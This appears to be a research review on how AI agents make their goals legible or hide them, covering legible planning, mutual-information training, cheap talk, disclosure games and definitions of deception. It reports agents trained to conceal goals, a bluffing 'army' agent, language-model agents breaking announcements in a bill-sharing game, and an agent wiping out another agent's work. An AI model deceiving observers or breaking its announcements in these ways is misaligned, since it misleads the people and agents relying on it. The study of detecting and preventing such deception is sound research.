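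Some of that loss came from odd behaviour. When its goal was on the left, the robot went to the leftmost visible square, then stepped out of view and back several times before moving on. The simulated observer counted each appearance as new evidence, much as the agent whose process kept stopping counted each stop as new evidence of hostility. A person might well conclude instead that the robot was stuck.

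An observer can predict an agent correctly while believing something false about it. When Lepers and colleagues rewarded only predictable actions, the agent found a spot where it could push downwards forever. The observer thought the agent was somewhere else, where moving down would have made sense, and so predicted every move. Adding a small penalty per move made the agent finish its journey.

### Legible plans from ordinary planners

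Developers may be able to make an agent's goal easier to infer without a special planner. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, use an existing planner to generate up to 200 different plans for the same goal. They score each plan by computing how well an observer could infer the goal after every step, averaging the results, and subtracting a penalty for length. The agent then carries out the plan with the highest score.

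A robot can calculate legibility from the observer's picture of the task, which may differ from its own. In one example, a rescue robot searches a building while a commander follows it on a map that lacks the obstacles inside. The robot's most legible route crosses some of these obstacles, because on the commander's map a sensible detour around them would look like a turn towards another room.

The researchers tested the method on nine standard planning problems, with ten versions of each and four possible goals per version. The table gives averages with 200 candidate plans, relative to the most efficient plan.

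| Penalty for length | Legibility score | Plan length |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 1.54 | × 2.09 |
| 0.01 per step | × 1.16 | × 1.36 |
| 0.1 per step | × 1.01 | × 1.00 |

Considering more plans can make things worse if longer plans aren't penalized. Going from 100 candidates to 200 raised the average legibility score only from 1.43 to 1.54 times that of the shortest plan, but raised average length from 1.47 to 2.09 times, because the planner had found loops of actions that kept raising the score. Results also varied widely between problems. When the observer saw every action, plans for moving around a campus became 32% more legible with 10% more steps, while plans for stacking blocks became 2.4 times as legible but over six times as long. In an intruder-detection problem, legibility didn't improve.

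The scores from this method and the OAMDP studies show that the agents could influence a simulated observer whose reasoning they already knew. None of this work measured what people inferred from the resulting plans.

### Sharing or hiding a goal without an observer model

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, do without an observer model altogether. They train an agent, Alice, to maximise

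expected reward + k × I(action; goal | state)

The second term is the mutual information between her goal and her action, given her state. It rewards her for revealing the goal when k is positive and for hiding it when k is negative.

To calculate this term, Strouse and colleagues average Alice's policies over all her possible goals, which gives the habit she would seem to follow if nobody knew her goal. The mutual information is the average divergence between her policy for each goal and this habit. For example, if Alice has two equally likely goals and always turns left for one and right for the other, each turn reveals 1 bit, whereas going straight on for both reveals nothing. During training, she receives k times the divergence at each step as an extra reward, so she also learns to seek or avoid places where she will have to reveal her goal.

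In the first experiment, Alice moved around a grid of 25 squares, and her goal was either the top left or the top right corner. With a positive k, she shared her goal by going sideways as soon as she could. With a negative k, she hid it by going up as far as possible before turning. She still took the shortest route in both cases.

Strouse and colleagues then trained a second agent, Bob, who had to reach the same corner but could learn which one it was only by watching Alice. They trained ten Bobs with each Alice and kept the best. Bob took about 30% longer when Alice hid her goal than when she shared it, and Alice beat him to the corner more often. With an Alice trained only on the task, the results fell in between, closer to those for the sharing version, so her actions had been sending Bob useful signals even though she had no reason to inform him.

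In the second experiment, Alice and Bob each needed a key to enter one of two doors, and Bob had the shorter route. Alice could pick up a key for the right door, which revealed the goal, or hide the goal by making a detour for a master key that opened both. When she was trained to share information, or trained without an information term, she never took the master key, and Bob beat or tied with her in nearly every game. When training rewarded her for hiding the goal, she learned to fetch the master key about half the time, and Bob's success rate fell to well under half.

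The method is useful when a developer can't train an agent with the people or programs it will later meet. But mutual information measures what an ideal observer could learn, and a real one may learn less. Mutual information also doesn't depend on which action means what. If Alice could raise either arm without losing reward, she would earn just as much by raising the left one for the left-hand corner as for the right-hand corner. Bob trained for 200,000 steps while watching his Alice, so he could have learned either code. A stranger would have the same trouble as Hanabi agents in cross-play, unless the code happened to match what people expect.

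### Changing how others learn

Opponent shaping is a different way to influence other agents. Its best-known method is LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. An ordinary learning agent improves its policy as if the other agent's policy were fixed. A LOLA agent anticipates the other's next learning step and tries to increase

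V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂(θ₁))

where V₁ is its own expected reward, θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings of the two policies, and Δθ₂ is the change the other agent is about to make. Later methods such as Model-Free Opponent Shaping (2022) learn by trial and error how to influence an opponent over a whole period of learning, so they don't need to calculate that change.

Suppose an agent always retaliates when another defects. A learning opponent may come to cooperate because defecting no longer benefits it, whether or not it regards the retaliation as a threat. An agent that shapes its opponent's learning this way never has to estimate what the opponent believes about it, so it can notice that it looks hostile only through a change in the opponent's behaviour. Shaping also needs an opponent that keeps learning over many encounters, so it wouldn't help a car that meets a pedestrian once.

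### When is it enough to say so?

A robot could also announce its goal. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) adds messages to the observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP). At each step, the agent chooses an action and either sends a message, which carries a penalty, or stays silent. The observer updates its belief based on both the action and the message or silence.

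In their experiments, the simulated observer expected the agent to send a correct message 40% of the time, a false one 10% of the time and no message the other 50%. If there are two possible goals with one message for each, the observer therefore considers a message four times as likely if it is true as if it is false, so receiving it raises a 50% belief in the goal it names to 80%. Suppose the agent with the direct and bent paths can send such a message with a penalty of 0.1, and the observer treats the message and the path as independent evidence.

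| Choice | Cost | Observer's belief in the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, silent | 10 | 50% |
| Direct path with message | 10.1 | 80% |
| Bent path, silent | 11 | 90% |
| Bent path with message | 11.1 | 97% |

Taking the direct path and sending a message is best when w is between about 0.2 and 5.1. Above 5.1, the agent does best to send the message and also bend its path. Bending without a message is never the best choice here, even though the observer trusts the message less than the bend. The threshold of 1.7 applies only to an agent that can't send messages.

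Words are most useful when the action can't show what the agent meant. In another of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, a robot sorts rubbish but sometimes drops an item in the wrong bin. An observer who sees a bottle land in the trash can't tell whether the robot's arm slipped or the robot classifies bottles as trash. The robot can't clear this up afterwards by moving better, but it can by sending a message that names the intended bin. None of the models in Payne's nuclear crises explained their accidents this way, although they could have.

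An agent can also use its actions to convey what its limited set of messages cannot. In a maze with five possible goals, each message could name only a colour or a shape. The agent's first moves ruled out two of the goals, the message "green" made a third unlikely, and "square" made a fourth unlikely. Miura and Zilberstein tested how well different planning programs handled such problems, but did not test whether people understood the result.

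An announcement may not be enough if the observer can't receive it. The three Claude agents that fought over a server had no ready-made way to talk to each other. A pedestrian may be looking elsewhere or misunderstand a car's display. But words can work better than movement when people notice them, as the car's confidence display did in the study by Luo and colleagues.

The observer also needs a reason to believe the message. A robot helping someone clear a table gains nothing by naming the wrong cup, but a driver who wants to go first might say "I can't stop" whether or not it is true. If honest and dishonest agents are equally likely to send a message, the ratio of four in the example drops to one, and the observer learns nothing from it. An action is harder to fake if it would be a bad choice for an agent with a different goal, though an agent that gains enough from being misread may still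 take it.

An announcement also has to remain true. Cicero sent honest messages in Diplomacy and then sometimes changed its plans. An agent that announces a goal should therefore recheck the announcement whenever it replans, and send a correction if the announcement no longer matches the plan. The agent must also identify its own goal correctly, which is difficult for language models that predict their own behaviour poorly.

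### Threats and commitments

Nearly all these experiments are about which of several goals an agent is pursuing, but misunderstandings between agents are often about something else. When one agent locks a file, the other may know which file it wants and still wonder whether the lock is a threat. Making the goal clearer wouldn't answer that question, and could make the first agent look more determined to keep others out.

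Miura and Zilberstein's 2024 paper has the example closest to a commitment. A car has to pass an obstacle in its lane while another car approaches, and the observer wants to know whether the first car will yield or insist on going first. The first car can move towards the edge of its lane, change speed or flash its headlights. But the planner treats the other driver as passive, so nothing that driver does can change the first car's decision.

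A planner that assumes a passive observer can't represent a real threat, because a threat concerns what the agent would do if the observer refused to comply, and a passive observer can't refuse. Promises that depend on what the observer does have the same problem. The planner could include types such as "will retaliate if you restart the process", but it would also have to model the observer's choice, which brings back much of the difficulty of the interactive POMDP.

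Researchers could start by repeating the cup experiment with two agents sharing a workspace, but asking participants after each movement what they think the robot would do if they reached for the same cup. Comparing their answers with the robot's policy would show whether a path that makes the robot's goal clearer also makes people expect it to compete for the cup.

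## What changes when observers know the agent manages its signals?

Observers often trust an action because they think nobody chose it for its effect on them. If they find out that an agent has learned to choose its actions for that effect, they have less reason to trust what they see, even if the agent is honest.

Jervis studied this problem in diplomacy, according to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*. Governments trust indices because they seem hard to fake, but an actor that knows which indices its observers watch can try to manipulate them. Before D-Day, the Allies produced coded radio traffic for an army that didn't exist, and German commanders kept divisions near Calais to meet it. An observer who suspects such deception can't trust an index much more than a diplomatic note.

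How much information observers lose depends on which agents manage their signals. Suppose cooperative agents release a shared file promptly 90% of the time and uncooperative ones 30% of the time, because of how they work. An observer who starts from even odds and sees a prompt release becomes 75% sure that the agent is cooperative. If half of the uncooperative agents learn to release files as promptly as the cooperative ones, that falls to 60%. If all of them learn, it falls to 50%, and the cooperative agents get no credit for a prompt release even though their behavior hasn't changed. But if only the cooperative agents learn, and they release the file promptly every time, the observer's confidence rises to 77%. The robots that bend their paths to make their goals clear are like these cooperative agents, because they manage their signals in a way that gives observers more information.

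### A weak army that stands its ground

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) analyses a game that shows both outcomes. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. A rival sees that choice and then decides whether to attack. The rival scores 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone. The army gets 2 points if the rival doesn't attack. It also gets 1 point for doing what suits it, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak.

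If the army ignored the rival, a strong army would defend and a weak one would retreat. Its action would be an unintended signal, and the rival could read it perfectly. Now suppose a weak army works out that the rival attacks only armies that retreat. It gets 1 point for retreating and 2 for defending, so it defends. Every army now defends, and the rival learns nothing from seeing one do so. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium. (In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.)

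If retreating were worth 3 points to a weak army instead of 1, it would retreat even though the rival would then attack. This is a separating equilibrium, in which weak and strong armies act differently although both know that the rival is watching. Under Spence's condition for a costly signal, defending identifies a strong army only if a weak one would have to give up more than 2 points to imitate it, because being left alone is worth 2 points.

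Weak armies can also imitate strong ones only some of the time. Suppose only 30% of armies are strong and retreating is again worth 1 point to a weak one. If all weak armies defended, the rival would attack every army. In equilibrium, weak armies defend three times in seven, so an army that defends is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the rival attacks half of the armies that defend.

| Game | What a weak army does | Rival's belief that a defending army is strong | How often the rival decides correctly |
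|---|---|---|---|
| 90% strong, armies ignore the rival | Retreats | 100% | 100% |
| 90% strong, retreat worth 1 | Defends | 90% | 90% |
| 90% strong, retreat worth 3 | Retreats | 100% | 100% |
| 30% strong, retreat worth 1 | Defends 43% of the time | 50% | 70% |

In the second and fourth games, the rival would decide correctly just as often if it observed nothing. In the fourth, strong armies also suffer, because they look like weak ones and the rival attacks half of them.

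*Signal Jamming and Limit Pricing* (Rasmusen, 1997) studies similar manipulation between firms. A potential competitor judges a market by the profits of the firm already there, and that firm can distort them. Whether the competitor can tell how large the market is depends on how likely a large market was to begin with and how much a monopoly is worth.

### How much can cheap talk convey?

An agent whose actions have lost their credibility may still be able to tell observers something useful if its interests partly agree with theirs. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows a number and a receiver who has to act on it, and showed that in equilibrium the sender reports only a range that contains the number. In the equilibrium with the most ranges, the receiver does better the more their preferences agree.

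Suppose an agent knows its job on a shared computer will take between 0 and 100 minutes, with every length equally likely. The scheduler wants to reserve exactly as much time as the job needs, but the agent would like 10 minutes extra. If the scheduler believed the exact figures the agent reported, the agent would add 10 minutes to each. The scheduler would learn to subtract the 10 minutes, and the agent would then add more.

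Two vague messages avoid this. If "short" means under 30 minutes and "long" means anything above, the scheduler reserves 15 minutes for a short job and 65 for a long one. An agent with a 20-minute job wants 30 minutes, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "short". An agent with a 35-minute job wants 45, which is closer to 65, so it truthfully says "long". An agent with a job of exactly 30 minutes wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65.

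Lecture slides from Columbia University derive the rule for finding such boundaries. In this example, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the extra time the agent wants.

| Extra minutes the agent wants | Most informative ranges it can credibly report | Scheduler's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact time | 0 minutes |
| 5 | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 | 13 minutes |
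| 10 | 0–30, 30–100 | 18 minutes |
| 25 or more | None | 29 minutes |

Even a threat that does its sender no direct harm can be informative. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) points out that a threat may damage a relationship well beyond the matter in dispute. A state that cares little about the matter therefore has a reason not to bluff.

### When an agent says nothing

In Sobel and Crawford's model the sender can lie freely. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check. The buyer can also tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom proves that the salesman then discloses everything that matters, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

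Suppose agents can show a verified record of how often they have kept their agreements, and that records of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% are equally common. If nobody showed a record, observers would expect the average, 60%. Agents with 90% and 70% would gain by showing theirs. Observers would then expect 40% from the rest, so agents with 50% would show theirs too. Only agents with 30% would have no reason to, so observers would infer that any agent that didn't show its record had kept 30% of its agreements.

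Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025) gives two conditions under which this reasoning fails: disclosure may be costly, or the sender may have nothing to disclose. To illustrate the second, suppose half of all agents have never kept a record, and that they are as reliable on average as those that have. If agents with 50% and 30% reliability also stay silent, observers expect 53% from a silent agent. The 50% agents are therefore better off silent, while those with 70% still prefer to show their records.

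People don't always follow the theory, either. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites a study in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings.

An agent that stays silent to protect its user's privacy may therefore seem to be hiding something. Releasing everything may not help if observers can't read it all. In a second version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that any fact he leaves out is no more favourable than the least favourable one he reports.

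### A helpful AI that makes things worse

An AI's inability to stay credibly silent can harm the party it is trying to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a game between a defender and an attacker. The world is in state A or B with equal probability, and neither player knows which. The defender guesses the state or declines to guess, and the attacker simultaneously chooses L or R. Each cell lists the defender's points first.

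| Defender | Attacker chooses L | Attacker chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without help, the defender declines, since a wrong guess is so costly. The attacker expects this and chooses R, so the defender gets 3.

Suppose the game also includes an AI that knows the state, wants the defender to do well and can tell the defender the state in private. Whatever the attacker does, a correct guess is worth 1 point more to the defender than declining, so the AI always tells. The attacker knows that the AI is there, expects a correct guess and switches to L. The defender now gets 2. If the AI kept quiet at this point, the defender would get only 1, so the AI can't do better by keeping quiet once the attacker expects it to help. The attacker switches because it knows what the AI would do, even though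 it never sees a message or an action from the AI.

In a second game, the AI can speak only in public, and its statements are verifiable. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without the AI, the attacker can't tell which and makes a minor attack, which leaves the defender with 2 points either way. With the AI, a strong defender gets 3 because the AI makes its strength public and the attacker stays away. But the attacker now takes the AI's silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10 and lowers the defender's average from 2 to −3.5.

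Even if the AI in this game understands perfectly how the attacker will interpret its silence, it can't prevent the inference, because revealing the weakness would bring on the same attack. In both games, the defender would be as well off as before if the AI could commit in advance to revealing nothing.

### When does managing signals become deception?

An agent that can predict how others will read it can also exploit their mistakes. Sahbane and colleagues use a definition of deception that Francis Rhys Ward and three co-authors published in 2023. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition φ if

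1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about φ, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Under the behavioural definition of belief, T believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ was true, and would have acted differently after observing that φ was false. Intention works much as it does in the garage-fire example.

A weak army that defends meets all three conditions. It intends to prevent the attack, since it would retreat if it were certain to be left alone. The rival acts as though it had seen that the army was strong, and the army doesn't believe it is strong.

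Yet the rival already knew that one army in ten is weak, and after seeing this army defend, it still puts the chance of weakness at one in ten. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, discusses whether a signal is still deceptive when observers already account for possible imitation. Under the 2023 definition it is, because the rival is right about the odds but the weak army has kept it from learning of the weakness, which an honest retreat would have revealed.

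Other definitions leave out intention. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts behaviour as deceptive if it induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that serve the system's objectives. A buying agent that slows its concessions out of habit would be deceptive in this sense if sellers wrongly concluded that it was near its limit and gave it a better price. It would not be deceptive under the 2023 definition, since it wasn't trying to affect the sellers' decisions that way. The 2023 definition also does not cover an agent that foresees a profitable misreading but does not intend it, which is a serious gap for unintended signals.

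Observers who check an agent's statements for falsehoods can still be misled. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes research in which language models misled people through phrasing while remaining literally accurate.

### Would it be safer if agents didn't know?

Developers could try to build agents that never consider how others will react. Sahbane and colleagues did this in the army game by training the army as if its action couldn't affect the rival's decision. Weak armies then retreated, and the deception stopped.

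The same method failed in Sahbane and colleagues' second game. The signaller knows a number from 0 to 2, and the other player bets on it. The signaller usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong one. It can earn points only by influencing the other player, so an agent trained to ignore that influence learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues note that such training also prevents an agent from teaching, persuading or coordinating.

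An alternative called shielding lets the agent influence others, but the agent adopts a new policy only if it passes a test for deception. With shielding, the agent found the best honest policy in both games. But the test checks every possible situation and assumes that the other player's policy is known and fixed, which would be hard to arrange outside small games.

An agent that is unaware of its signals can also mislead observers. In the army game, the rival can read an unmanaged action because it knows exactly how weak and strong armies act when they aren't managing their signals. People and programs rarely know this much about an AI agent. The Rust agent that wiped out another agent's work may not have known how that looked, but the other agent still took it for sabotage. An agent without an observer model will keep sending the same misleading signal because it has no way to notice the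 mistake.

An agent that can predict how observers will interpret its actions could correct a false impression, but might do so only when the impression hurts it. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, no model explained its accidents to its rival, and GPT-5.2 saw an advantage in one of the false impressions. The case for giving agents this ability is therefore strongest where they gain from being understood and weakest where they compete.

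### Cooperation or deceit?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show that modelling others better pushes agents in one direction. In Anthropic's server experiment, the Rust agent used its foresight both to make peace and to pick a contest it expected to win. Starace and colleagues cite work by Thilo Hagendorff in which advanced language models, unlike earlier ones, could induce false beliefs in other agents. This is evidence of what models can do, but not of how often they would choose to do it.

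*When Agents Lie* suggests that whether an agent keeps its announcements depends heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 62% of them in another. In a third game, five agents share a restaurant bill. Each gets 3 points if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones, but an individual agent always gets more points by ordering the expensive meal.

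When Claude and GPT-5.2 played this game together, about 90% of the agents began by announcing a cheap meal and ordering an expensive one. By the fourth round, they all announced and ordered the expensive meal. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, while their earnings stayed at 2. Once nobody believed the false announcements, the agents stopped making them, but they didn't become more cooperative.

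Llama 4 Maverick did badly in the same game, apparently because it treated announcements as commitments. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points per round, compared with 2.62 for the others, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. It did slightly worse still when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

Observers that keep learning can remove an agent's gain from deceiving them. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a team to explore a grid, then replaced one member with an agent trained to maximize only its own score. It learned to send misleading messages and scored 103.7, compared with 45.5 when it couldn't send any. After the rest of the team was allowed to adapt, the agent's score fell to 32.9. This erased its large gain, but scores varied too much between episodes to tell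 whether it ended up worse off than with no messages.

None of these experiments varied how well an agent modelled others while holding its incentives fixed. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) comes closer. One agent knows where a treasure is, and another has to infer the location from the first agent's movements, expressions and answers. The experimenters vary how deeply an agent reasons about the other's beliefs and whether the two agents' scores move in the same or opposite directions. If deeper reasoning by the first agent helped the second in cooperative games and hurt it in competitive ones, modelling would simply be making the first agent better at whatever its score rewarded.

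### Remedies that don't rely on the agent's good intentions

A binding commitment to silence would end the guessing game. The attacker would choose R, and the defender would get 3 again. A promise alone isn't enough, because once the attacker expects silence, the AI can raise the defender's score to 4 by breaking its promise. The attacker would want proof, for example that the AI has no private channel to the defender. To be credible, the AI has to give up that extra point and the freedom to respond to events it didn't foresee, as leaders do when they tie their hands in a crisis.

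Publishing the agent's decision rule gives observers the true probability of each action instead of a guess. The army game in which 30% of armies are strong shows how much this can matter if the army is bound to its rule before it knows its own strength.

| Rule for weak armies | Strong army's points | Weak army's average points | How often the rival decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; they choose for themselves | 2 | 1 | 70% |
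| Always retreat | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| Defend 42% of the time | 3 | 1.42 | 71% |

The honest rule leaves weak armies no worse off than they would be with no rule, and everyone else gains. But an army that could turn out to be strong or weak would do better on average under the third rule. That rule keeps the odds that a defending army is strong just above even, so the rival leaves all defenders alone. The rival learns almost nothing useful from watching, even though it knows the rule. Publishing the rule therefore prevents surprises, but observers also need some say in choosing it.

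A published rule also helps opponents. Rani's attackers could infer most buyers' limits once they had learned the agent's policy. When the rule is a neural network, people can't simply read it. Mattsson and colleagues mention that one could run a copy of an opponent's AI, but the copy would need the opponent's private information to predict every move.

Conventions fixed in advance address a different problem, in which honest agents give the same action different meanings. If the agents sharing the restaurant bill had known whether an announcement was binding, the Llama agent might not have relied on the others. *When Agents Lie* recommends testing whether explicit instructions about this would help. A written description of the partner's conventions did help in Hanabi. But agents that follow a convention give up better moves that it doesn't cover, and newcomers have to learn it first. Conventions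 also don't stop agents from lying with the agreed signal.

Deliberate randomisation removes meaning from an action. Suppose the three agents fighting over a server had let a public draw decide whose program stayed. The losers would have had no reason to see the result as hostile, and the Rust agent couldn't have steered the contest. But the draw would have kept the slowest program a third of the time. Adding random noise to an agent's offers hides its limit from everyone, including partners who would have used that information to reach a deal sooner. Agents must also be unable to secretly repeat the draw until they like the result.
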